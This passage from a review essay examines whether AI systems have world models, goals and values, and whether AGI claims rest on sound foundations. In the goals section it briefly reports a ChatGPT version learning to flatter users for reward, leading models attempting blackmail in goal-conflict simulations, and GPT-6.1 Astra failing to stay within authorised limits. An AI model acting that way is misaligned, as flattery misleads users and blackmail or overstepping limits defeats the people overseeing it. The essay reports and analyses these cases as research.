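
The picture covers every input that either network can receive, so no test of outputs could reveal the difference. Block made a similar point with an impossible machine, but these networks exist. The experiment can't show that large language models are tangled, though. Training a network to copy a single skull doesn't favor representing symmetry only once. A network that had to draw millions of faces might learn symmetry as a shortcut, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data could have this effect. The comparison also can't isolate a cause, because the bred network grew from a simpler one over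 many generations while people selected what they liked.

Language models show some hints of similar trouble. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but it got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 added both correctly. In 2025 OpenAI's image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed every time with an ape's. Kumar and colleagues suspect that it had separate procedures for the two kinds of hand. Its training data may instead have included very few pictures of ape hands, and we can't tell from the mistakes alone which explanation is right.

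### Whether tangled structure does any harm

Two papers from November 2026 give some evidence that a network's internal organization affects what it can do next. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) studied how networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. For one example, the V-shaped curve y = |x|, they built a network by hand so that a single weight could change the slope on both sides. If further training on only the right side makes it steeper, the left side can become steeper too, and it can return to normal when the right side does. In an ordinary trained network, the same training damages the left side.

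After many such cycles, the orderly networks had forgotten much less than the ordinary ones, and so had networks from Picbreeder. The advantage depended on the new pattern fitting the network's existing structure and not being too far from the old one. This matters for continual learning, which GPT-5 lacks, as its memory score of zero showed. If the result holds for large models, tangled structure is one reason they can't simply keep learning after release. But the orderly networks so far have been tiny, and people designed them or bred them by hand.

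Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, found a way to encourage order during ordinary training. They added a second network that tries to compress the first one's internal activity, and penalised the first when its activity was hard to compress. They tested this on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as on a clock with 97 hours. In a typical run without the addition, a transformer mastered its training examples within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new ones. With the addition, the median run needed about twelve times fewer steps. (That counts only the transformer's steps, not the work of training the second network.)

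This result is encouraging for those who expect large models to become organized on their own. The ordinary transformer also developed regular internal patterns eventually, so gradient descent can produce them, though it may take a long time. But arithmetic with 97 numbers is far more regular than most of what people want AI to learn.

### A board inside the model

The best-known evidence that sequence prediction can produce a world model comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate small network, to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and it did so with high accuracy.

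A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers changed the model's internal activity to match a different board, and its moves changed accordingly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with a listener who has only heard the moves of your game called out and begins to call legal ones. You then find a grid made of two kinds of seeds that matches your game. If you swapped a seed and the listener's calls changed to match, you would conclude that the listener was using the grid.

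Later work simplified and extended this finding. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the model records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black or white, and that adding or subtracting a list of numbers in the model's internal activations is enough to change how it records a square. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board's layout from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy.

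Researchers disagree about how well organised this inner board is. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the model updates the board through many narrow rules, some of which apply only when particular squares are occupied. Vafa and colleagues retrained Othello models to output the whole board and often got a wrong board that happened to allow the right moves. The models had sometimes learned only enough about the board to choose a move.

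But what they had learned was still useful for other purposes. When Vafa and colleagues retrained an Othello transformer to judge which colour held more squares, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer trained from scratch. So a model can have a real but patchy world model, and a yes-or-no test for one is too crude. For frontier systems, Othello shows only that next-word training can produce such a model. The game has 64 squares and fixed rules, and the original researchers could generate millions of complete games, which nobody can do for medicine or business.

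### A shared workspace in Claude

According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's work happens outside awareness, while a small amount of information becomes available to the whole brain for speech, planning and reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic use evidence from Claude, a frontier model, to argue that it has something that works in a similar way.

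Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system would change if one input changed slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens averages such effects over many contexts to find the concepts the model is ready to put into words, even if it hasn't done so. If a model is asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the lens might pick up "spider" before the model writes "eight". By MindBlog's account, the model could report the concepts the lens found, reason deliberately with them and use them flexibly, but most of its processing was not available in these ways.

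If that is right, at least some of Claude's knowledge isn't fractured in Kumar's sense. Claude could use the same internal representation of a spider to answer a question about legs, write a poem and translate a sentence. But the lens detects only what a model could put into words, and the model's other representations could easily still be fractured. A concept that a model uses across many tasks can also be wrong.

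Anthropic was studying its own product, but it invited outside comment. Two of the commentators, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, had helped develop the theory for human brains. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that Anthropic's paper was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and points out that the finding doesn't settle whether Claude has experiences. That question doesn't need to be settled here, since a system could use one concept for many tasks without feeling anything.

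### Symbols and the things they are about

An orderly network could still be manipulating symbols that mean nothing to it. The psychologist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in a 1990 paper of that name. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry would lead only to more Chinese characters, so the learner would never find out what any of them meant.

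Harnad's solution was to connect some basic symbols to the senses. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes by sight has grounded those two words, and can then learn what "zebra" means from the description "a horse with stripes". On this account, a model trained only on text has the descriptions but no grounded words to start from.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the one that matters is reference, which means that an internal state is about something in the world. They draw on a theory from the philosophy of biology, in which a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and the system has the state because it carries that information. For example, a frog's nervous system has a fly detector because detecting flies fed the frog's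 ancestors.

Text carries information about the world because people wrote it after observing the world. Mollo and Millière think that training on human feedback can supply the remaining condition for a model to refer to things. When developers reward true answers about Peru, they strengthen internal states because those states carry accurate information about Peru. On this view, a model doesn't need eyes or a body to refer to things, and adding a camera wouldn't guarantee that it refers to them.

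*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that Mollo and Millière decline to say whether grounded models understand anything, and asks what grounding is good for if they don't say. Its use is fairly modest. If Mollo and Millière are right, nobody can dismiss a model's answers by claiming that its words couldn't be about anything. But a model could refer to something and still understand it very poorly, just as a person can refer to gravity and be wrong about nearly everything it does.

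*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) proposes levels of AGI based on how many of five components a system has, including the integration of bodily senses. Engineers can use this definition to decide what to build, but it can't show that sensory integration is necessary for general intelligence. To show that, someone would have to find a task that systems without it keep failing.

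### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun thinks such tasks are easy to find and involve the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes through the eyes, assuming each of the two million optic nerve fibres carries about one byte per second. The text used to train a large language model contains about as much data and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what children know about objects, space and cause.

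The comparison counts bytes, not useful information. One frame of video is nearly the same as the next, whereas people write things down partly because those things are worth knowing. People who have been blind from birth also understand the world well, although touch and hearing supply far fewer bytes than sight.

LeCun set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He wants a system to learn a world model mainly by watching, and then to plan by trying out actions in that model. Predicting every pixel of a video would be wasteful, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. In his design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network condenses the visible part of a video into a summary, and another predicts the summary of the hidden part. These summaries can omit unpredictable details such as the movement of the leaves.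 If the second network also learns how actions change the summary, a robot can compare possible actions and choose the one whose predicted result comes closest to its goal.

Results so far are promising but limited. In June 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. With it, robot arms in laboratories absent from its training data could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. This is good evidence that a system can learn useful physics by watching. But the tasks were short, and the robots were given pictures of the desired result. LeCun left Meta later that year to found a company pursuing this approach. No well-known system of this kind has come near the best language models at mathematics, programming or the ARC-AGI-3 games.

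LeCun's predictions about language models also have a mixed record. In early 2022 he said that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within a year, ChatGPT could answer questions like this. LeCun can reply that a model might learn the right sentence without learning the physics. The near-chance results of 2025 models on physically impossible videos give this argument some support.

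Language models may also get world models by writing them as programs, as Astra did for an ARC-AGI-3 maze. A person can read and correct such a model because it is ordinary code. It is much less clear whether this would work for a kitchen, which has no grid squares to count.

### What unfamiliar cases can reveal

If inner structure matters in practice, poor structure should eventually cause mistakes. But *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states that two representations can match on all observed data and still give different predictions about what happens when someone intervenes. A useful test therefore has to include an intervention.

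One way to test understanding is to give a system familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same problem. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which language models did well at arithmetic in base 10 but much worse in base 9, and other work in which changing the numbers in well-known school problems lowered scores. People also find base 9 harder, so a fair test compares the model's drop with theirs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model falls from 95% to 50% and people fall from 95% to 85%. The model's drop is 35 points larger, and that difference is the sign that its method is tied to familiar cases.

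The models in those studies are old, and newer ones have closed many such gaps. Their structure may have improved, or their training may just now cover the cases that used to be unfamiliar. Even passing ARC-AGI's private games doesn't rule out the second explanation, so a failure is again more informative than a pass.

Testing a system on new inputs doesn't help when it already covers the whole subject, as both skull networks do. The tester then has to ask for a new kind of output, such as a skull with its mouth open, or forces from a network that has only predicted positions. This usually means retraining the system and watching what it learns and what it forgets. Vafa and colleagues couldn't retrain o3, Claude or Gemini because the models' weights are private, though the companies that own them could.

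## Does general intelligence need goals and values of its own?

A machine that turned everything it could reach into paperclips would have a goal, though a terrible one. A program could also show good judgement without having a goal, if it gave wise answers about how to live but never tried to bring anything about.

Some critics of capability scores would say that the adviser isn't intelligent, because being intelligent means pursuing goals. Others would say that the paperclip machine isn't generally intelligent, because it can't tell whether a goal is worth pursuing. People often merge these criticisms into the complaint that AI has no goals or values of its own, but they rest on different arguments, and someone could accept one and reject the other.

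### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to invent reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, observes the result and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence". He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton thinks predicting the next word of a text doesn't count as a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world.

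Sutton thinks a system without a goal also can't learn properly, because nothing makes one action better than another. A goal can provide feedback long before the system reaches it. A chess program, for example, can keep a running estimate of its chance of winning and learn from each change in it:

Prediction error = reward + new estimate − old estimate

Suppose the program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, then captures a queen and raises the estimate to 0.8. The game isn't over, so the reward is still zero, but the prediction error is 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Because the error is positive, the program becomes more likely to make similar captures. Sutton says the same process, temporal difference learning, could guide someone through the ten years it takes to build a company.

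Patel objected that companies also train language models with rewards, and that one such model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a system has the goal of finding the proof. But he thinks mathematics is a special case, because the system already knows what each step will do, whereas in the physical world it would have to learn the consequences of its actions.

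This concession matters because developers now use rewards to train nearly all leading models, and for much more than mathematics. An agent trying to make a program pass its tests has a goal in Sutton's sense, since the program either works or doesn't. So his argument about goals applies mainly to models that have only learned to predict text.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton put more weight on other gaps. He said skilled use of language is about a quarter of intelligence. He also said he knew of no system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he allowed that someone might find an odd counterexample. The programs Astra wrote to model and solve an ARC-AGI-3 maze look like a counterexample. Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, limited the claim to models built from concepts the system discovered for itself. Astra may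 not meet that condition, because it probably learned the concept of a patrol from human writing. Its weights also did not change while it played, which Sutton considers disqualifying. But this is the familiar objection about continual learning, and a system could have a goal without being able to learn continually.

In the forum discussion *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a commenter accused Sutton of confusing intelligence with life. One of the commenter's examples was bacteria, which have goals, since they seek food and avoid hazards, but aren't intelligent. Sutton could accept this, because it shows only that having a goal isn't enough for intelligence. The other example was language models, which the commenter described as intelligent but not alive. This doesn't show that a system can be intelligent without goals, because many of these models now have goals in Sutton's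 sense.

### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose that AI should learn mostly from the results of its own actions. They object to rewards based on a person's opinion of an untried answer. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who eats the cake has better evidence. A system that learns only from the expert can't discover a good recipe that the expert would dismiss.

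Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people over many years. It then produced 100 million more by trial and error, using software that checks proofs. They want agents to learn like this from the wider world, over months or years, with rewards based on measures such as exam results, energy use or the strength of a material.

People would still choose the goals. If a user asked to get fitter, a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. If it chose a bad reward, the user's later satisfaction would help correct it. Some correction would be necessary, because an agent rewarded for step count might tell the user to shake the phone, which would raise the count without any exercise.

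The proposal is mostly a plan. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did best in simulations with clear rewards and didn't carry over to open-ended problems. They also suggest that pursuing even one simple reward in a complicated world might produce broad intelligence, because it would require so many skills. If so, the choice of reward would hardly affect how intelligent the system became. Sutton told Patel that the reward is "arbitrary". It might be winning for a chess program or nuts for a squirrel. He thinks the system needs a goal, but he doesn't require that it chose the goal or that the goal is good.

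### Relevance and staying alive

Some biologists and philosophers think that general intelligence needs goals of its own, not goals supplied by a programmer or a user. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, start from the difficulty that anyone solving a problem must first pick out what is relevant to it. A cook who smells burning could attend to the colour of the tiles, the day of the week or the pan on the stove. The pan matters because she doesn't want a fire. If nothing were good or bad for her, nothing in the kitchen would be relevant.

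Jaeger and colleagues trace good and bad to the way living things maintain themselves. A cell's enzymes drive the reactions that supply material for more enzymes, and if this cycle stops, the cell dies. Even a bacterium therefore has its own standard, that the right thing to do is whatever keeps it alive, while machines have only the purposes that someone else gave them.

They then argue that no algorithm could fully reproduce this ability to find what is relevant. A program that searches for the relevant facts must first select where to look, which is another problem of relevance that needs its own search, and so on without end. The programmer can't solve this by listing what all relevant things have in common, because they have nothing in common. Jaeger had already concluded in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) that AGI is impossible within the current algorithmic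 framework, however large the models become.

Organisms would also face the endless search if nothing stopped it. Evolution gave bacteria detectors for chemicals that affected their ancestors' survival, so a bacterium doesn't have to decide which chemicals to detect. Training can do something similar for a language model. It adjusts the model's weights until the model usually responds to the parts of a long request that matter, without anyone writing a rule to identify them. Jaeger and colleagues would say that the standard still came from outside, because people supplied the data and the rewards. However, the bacterium didn't choose the environment that shaped its detectors either.

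Jaeger and colleagues' conclusion is also weaker than it first appears. They argue that an algorithm can't capture relevance *completely*, but people often overlook relevant things, and a machine needs only to do as well as people. They accept that algorithms can mimic parts of the process. If this mimicry could become good enough for any kind of mental work, their theory would be compatible with AGI under every capability-based definition.

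To rule that out, they would need to identify work that mimicry can't do. The most plausible candidate is deciding what the problem is. Models designed useless AI evaluations for METR, as Jaeger's theory would predict, but the cause could equally be a lack of training on work that software can't easily mark. If models improve at this work with training, as they did at programming, that would favor the second explanation.

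### What would "its own" add?

The cognitive scientist Luc Beaudoin distinguishes top-level goals from derived ones in *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*. For example, visiting a relative may be a top-level goal, and buying a ticket and packing a bag are goals derived from it. Current agents derive goals well. Claude Fable considered 22 businesses when Mollick asked for one, but the goal of starting a business was Mollick's. Beaudoin thinks there is an important difference between systems that pursue assigned goals and systems that can generate, revise and abandon top-level goals.

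Evolution made people hungry, and parents and teachers shaped many of their ambitions, so the difference can't simply be that a top-level goal has no outside source. AI systems also acquire goals that nobody intended. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that learned to flatter users because positive responses earned rewards, and it concludes that AI agents already promote goals of their own. Even if that is right, the flattery made the model worse and no more intelligent.

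Perhaps a system has goals of "its own" if it can decide what to do when nobody has told it. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested this with a potion-brewing game in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. On each turn, players chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, which had two ingredients for easy potions and four for hard ones. Some recipes gave clues to others. Players had 144 turns of free choice, then a surprise test on all six potions. They received no extra reward for learning the recipes.

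The researchers compared 175 people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each model 50 times. People explored the potions gradually and in different ways. Most models either found one recipe and kept repeating it or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were very similar. Asking models to reason step by step or to answer as a student would made little difference.

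These results suggest that the models were less curious than people, but not that they couldn't have goals. Repeating a known recipe is a sensible way to brew as many potions as possible, and a user who wanted the model to learn all six could have asked for that. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in the main experiment, and newer models may behave differently. However, Molinaro and colleagues reached the same conclusion with GPT-5.4, which played the original version on screen. This kind of curiosity could still be valuable in research, where nobody can list in advance everything worth learning.

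A system's goal is hard to identify from its behaviour alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites the objection that behavioural tests break down when goals are vague or several agents interact. For example, a model that keeps brewing the same potion might be trying to succeed, avoiding effort or favouring the first item on the list.

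Choosing one's own goals also seems separate from being good at achieving them. A taxi driver who can reach any address in London knows the city just as well even though passengers choose the destinations. In law, too, an agent is someone who acts for another person, and *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) applies this sense of the word to AI. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats agency as independent of intelligence and divides it into three qualities: keeping the same preferences across tasks, working without supervision, and persisting when a plan fails. A simple program could score highly on all three, while a very intelligent one that asked permission at every step would score poorly on working without supervision.

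Some jobs require people to set their own goals. The head of a laboratory has to choose what to study, and a system that always waited for instructions couldn't replace her. An economic definition of AGI would therefore count this ability to the extent that employers pay for it. But a system could choose goals for an employer, as she does, even if none of them mattered to it in Jaeger's sense.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

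Whether a system's goals are good is a separate matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because he pictured intelligence and goals as axes at right angles. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His best-known illustration is a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips. Greater intelligence would make the machine better at producing them but wouldn't give it a reason to stop.

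A standard formula from decision theory makes the thesis plausible:

Expected value of an action = Σ P(outcome given the action) × U(outcome)

P represents what the agent knows about the world, and U represents how much it values each outcome. Suppose a doctor knows that treatment A gives a patient a 90% chance of survival and treatment B gives a 40% chance. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.4, so the doctor chooses A. A murderer with the same medical knowledge values death at 1 and survival at 0, so A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.6, and he chooses B. The doctor and the murderer are equally good at predicting what each treatment will do.

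The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system can't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a system whose goal was to become stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't predict that advanced AI will have bad goals.

Language models learn knowledge and values from the same text, and the same weights affect both, whereas the formula keeps the two separate. A model that learns more about people will probably learn more about what they consider right. But it can know what people value without acting on it, just as a successful fraudster can. *How to Count AIs* reports that in simulations designed to create conflicts between goals, leading models sometimes attempted blackmail. This doesn't prove Bostrom's thesis, but it counts against the hope that enough intelligence will make a system behave well.

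### Can a general intelligence question its goals?

Ben Geudens (2026), in *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, argues that a system with goals it can't question isn't generally intelligent. He would add two requirements to any definition of AGI:

- **Epistemic generality:** the system can find and correct false assumptions in its picture of the world, including basic ones that its makers supplied.
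- **Normative generality:** the system can recognise that a goal is incoherent, harmful, based on a mistake or not worth pursuing.

Geudens finds it arbitrary to call a system general if it can revise its plans but not its goals. He also distrusts the companies and governments that now choose those goals, and he wants a test of whether a system can tell its creators that their goals are foolish.

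Much of this is compatible with Bostrom's thesis. The paperclip machine could discover that its map of the world's iron was wrong, so it could have some epistemic generality. It could also notice that two of its instructions contradicted each other. The disagreement is about whether it could recognise that paperclips aren't worth pursuing at the cost of everything else. To judge that, it would need some other standard to compare them with. If it already cares about human welfare, it can reject the paperclips for that reason, but then it was never purely a paperclip machine. If it cares only about paperclips, more reasoning won't obviously give it a reason to stop.

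Someone who believes in moral facts could reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover that destroying the world is wrong, just as it might discover a theorem. But this discovery would restrain the system only if it also motivated it. Defenders of Bostrom can accept that moral facts exist and deny that knowing them would change every possible agent's goals. Others hold that anyone who truly understands that an act is wrong has at least some motivation not to do it. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, and benchmark scores will not resolve the disagreement.

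The argument is also partly about what "intelligence" means. Geudens calls the paperclip machine an idiot, while Bostrom calls it intelligent and dangerous, but both expect it to behave the same way. Sutton would side with Bostrom. When Patel suggested giving AI good values, Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on.

### Wisdom as a skill

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, connect judgement with intelligence in a less controversial way. They say current AI is smart but not wise. People need wisdom for problems they can't solve by calculation, for example because the values at stake have no common scale or nobody can list the possible outcomes. In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history.

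It is sensible for the cardiologist to trust her own judgement and to trust people who know more, and wisdom lies in recognising which rule suits the case. Johnson and colleagues classify this as metacognition, along with knowing the limits of one's knowledge, looking for other points of view and balancing conflicting interests. They would rather teach AI to reason in these ways than give it a fixed list of "right" values, because people disagree about values and today's values may prove mistaken.

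They hope that wise machines would also be kinder, because people who reason wisely tend to be more cooperative and to care more about the common good. But abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. GPT-5, for example, combined mathematical skill with amnesia. Good reasoning can also serve bad goals. In another of their examples, a political consultant imagines that his candidate has lost and works out what might have gone wrong, a method that would work equally well for a candidate who planned to abolish elections.

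A system could use metacognition for good or bad ends, so metacognition is compatible with Bostrom's thesis. It is also sensible to include in a definition of AGI, because a system that can't recognize when a task is beyond its ability will make avoidable mistakes. DeepMind's framework already includes it as one of ten faculties. Johnson and colleagues don't define AGI by wisdom, and their preprint's main evidence that AI lacks wisdom comes from models that are now old.

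### Testing moral competence

None of the main definitions of AGI includes having good goals. Some include social skills, but a system could use them to deceive people.

*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, tests moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas. It scores a model's reasoning against more than 23,000 criteria written by experts, such as whether the model notices who could be harmed and weighs one consideration against another. Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science tests didn't predict how well they did. This is some evidence that moral reasoning is a separate skill, but a model that reasons well about honesty can still deceive someone.

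In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask how testers could distinguish real moral competence from imitation. They recommend unfamiliar cases that misleadingly resemble familiar ones. For example, a man might donate sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. A competent answer could discuss how the family will explain this to the child, but it shouldn't object that the donation is incest, because it isn't. A model that merely matches the words "father", "son" and "sperm" to a well-known taboo may get this wrong. They also point out that cultures disagree about many moral questions, so testers often can't mark one answer as correct.

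Johnson and colleagues suggest adapting tests psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. Human raters would score a system's reasoning about what should happen next in a detailed dilemma. Some dilemmas would involve choices an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. But Johnson and colleagues don't think any test can replace watching how a system behaves once people start to rely on it.

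Companies already base release decisions on behaviour that capability scores leave out. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Under a definition based only on capability, this failure would not affect the model's rating.

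The decision doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Astra had bad values. It may have misunderstood its limits, which would be a lack of ability, or it may have understood them and carried on because that helped it finish the task. Either would be a good reason not to release it. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the report, so the company presumably thought it could correct or contain the problem.

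The case also shows why companies may be reluctant to build what Geudens wants. Until testers can reliably tell whether a model rejected a foolish instruction for good reasons or ignored a sensible one for bad reasons, a cautious company will probably prefer a model that does what it is told.

### Consciousness

Some people think general intelligence also requires consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be the system. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that intelligence requires understanding, that understanding requires awareness, and that no computation can produce awareness.

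Penrose relied on the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement that the rules can't prove. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so their insight must go beyond any such rules. The usual reply is that they can see this only if they know the rules are consistent. If a set of rules describes a mathematician's own reasoning, she might have no way to be sure that they are consistent.

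Most of the other arguments about goals and values don't depend on consciousness. Jaeger and colleagues think consciousness grew out of the same process that lets organisms find what is relevant, but they attribute goals to bacteria without claiming that bacteria are conscious. Sutton's definition and Geudens's two requirements don't mention consciousness.

Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition because they are interested in what systems can do, and because scientists have no agreed way to measure consciousness. If two systems could do the same work, they would have much the same effect on employment and research even if only one of them felt anything. That difference would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat them, but people can ask how they ought to treat an animal without first deciding how intelligent it is.

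## Is the question of foundations neglected, and would an answer change the forecasts?

Critics who disagree about whether general intelligence needs understanding, goals or good judgement often share a complaint about the wider debate. They say that people argue over dates and scores without asking what general intelligence rests on. Different critics supply different parts of the argument, which together run:

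1. People who say that AGI is near argue from capability scores.
2. These scores are evidence of general intelligence only if some view of what it rests on is correct.
3. The people who make the claims have not examined that view.
4. Therefore their claims that AGI is near are unsupported.

### Testing the premises

The first premise fits the company leaders who announced AGI in September 2026 and the AI Futures Project, which calculates its dates from trends in test results. It is a weaker fit for respondents to the AI Impacts surveys, who could base their answers on anything they liked, and for Khoja and Hiscott, who began with a list of abilities that AI still lacks.

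*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) makes a good case for the second premise. It calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Anyone who writes an intelligence test therefore has to decide which behaviour counts as good. Morris and colleagues set out to provide only a common language for comparing systems, but they left physical tasks off their grid without explaining why. Other researchers have adopted a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an ordinary American home. A system could do very well on the grid and fail the coffee test, and no score can show which of the two matters more.

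A measurement can be useful before anyone can explain what it measures. People used thermometers for well over a century before physicists worked out what heat was. They trusted them because the readings were consistent and predicted other things, such as when water would freeze. People could come to trust capability scores in the same way, if the scores predicted how well a system does other work. So far they have done this only in part, since AI looked close to professional standard on GDPval but far from it on the Remote Labor Index.

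Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also mention a reason for keeping inner processes out of the definition. Whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results is an open empirical question, and a definition shouldn't decide it. If the definition of AGI required human-like understanding, a machine that did everything people do by other means would not count, and nobody would have learned whether the understanding was necessary.

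The third premise is false as a claim about research. The experiments on orbits, Othello and the skull networks were all about what underlies good performance, and Anthropic has studied the same question in its own models. Linguists are arguing about it too. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints articles together with other researchers' commentaries, accepted one on what language models mean for linguistics. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer the commentaries on it in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*.

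In 2026 *Current Directions in Psychological Science* devoted an issue to human and machine minds. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?*, it ends with an article by the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, who think neither psychology nor AI has solid foundations. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, they complain that psychology has a history of weak theories and that AI researchers have a history of mistaking their products for theories of the mind, or even for minds. If they are right, plenty of people study foundations, but many do it badly.

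A narrower version of the premise is more plausible. When Huang posted that AGI had arrived, he cited no research. Companies probably spend far more on making models more capable than on finding out how they work. But without a comparison of funding or numbers of researchers, the claim that foundations are neglected is only an impression.

Even a sound version of this argument would not show that AGI is far away, because the claim that AGI is near could be unsupported and still true. It would show only that the date of AGI depends on whether present methods are sufficient, and that this can't be determined from rising scores alone.

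### What researchers think of present methods

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey in which 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This is strong evidence that doubt was widespread, but it doesn't mean the chance of failure is 76%. Someone who answered "unlikely" might have put the chance of success at 5% or at 40%. The survey also came out before GPT-5, when "current approaches" meant something different. Companies now train models much more on problems with checkable answers and run them as agents that write code and keep notes. A respondent might call this more scaling or a new approach. The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is newer, but its published figures concern when AGI will arrive, not which methods will produce it.

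Someone can also doubt present methods and still expect AGI fairly soon. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever". He still expects AGI in "probably 5–25 years", because he thinks someone will discover a different and much more efficient method. He guesses that a human-level system could be trained from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card.

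Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome, and people with that same design invented farming, science and rockets. So at least one learning method can do what language models can't yet do, and he thinks its core is fairly simple. But the brain is little help in predicting how soon people will find such a method. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and Byrnes notes that decades of work on how the cortex learns have produced dozens of conflicting theories.

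### Five kinds of limit

Sceptics often say that language models "can't" do something but don't explain what would stop them. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts the sceptics' arguments by the kind of limit they imply.

| Kind of limit | Claim about human-level language | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No computer could produce it | Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem |
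| Complexity | A computer could produce it, but might need an impossible amount of time | Jerry Fodor's argument that a mind must work out which of its many beliefs a new event affects |
| Learnability | A computer could produce it in reasonable time, but a language model couldn't learn to do so from a feasible amount of data | LeCun's argument that language models lack a world model |
| Capacity | A language model is too simple a kind of program to do it | The description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that stitch together phrases they have seen |
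| Category error | Producing it isn't computation at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that text alone can't teach meaning |

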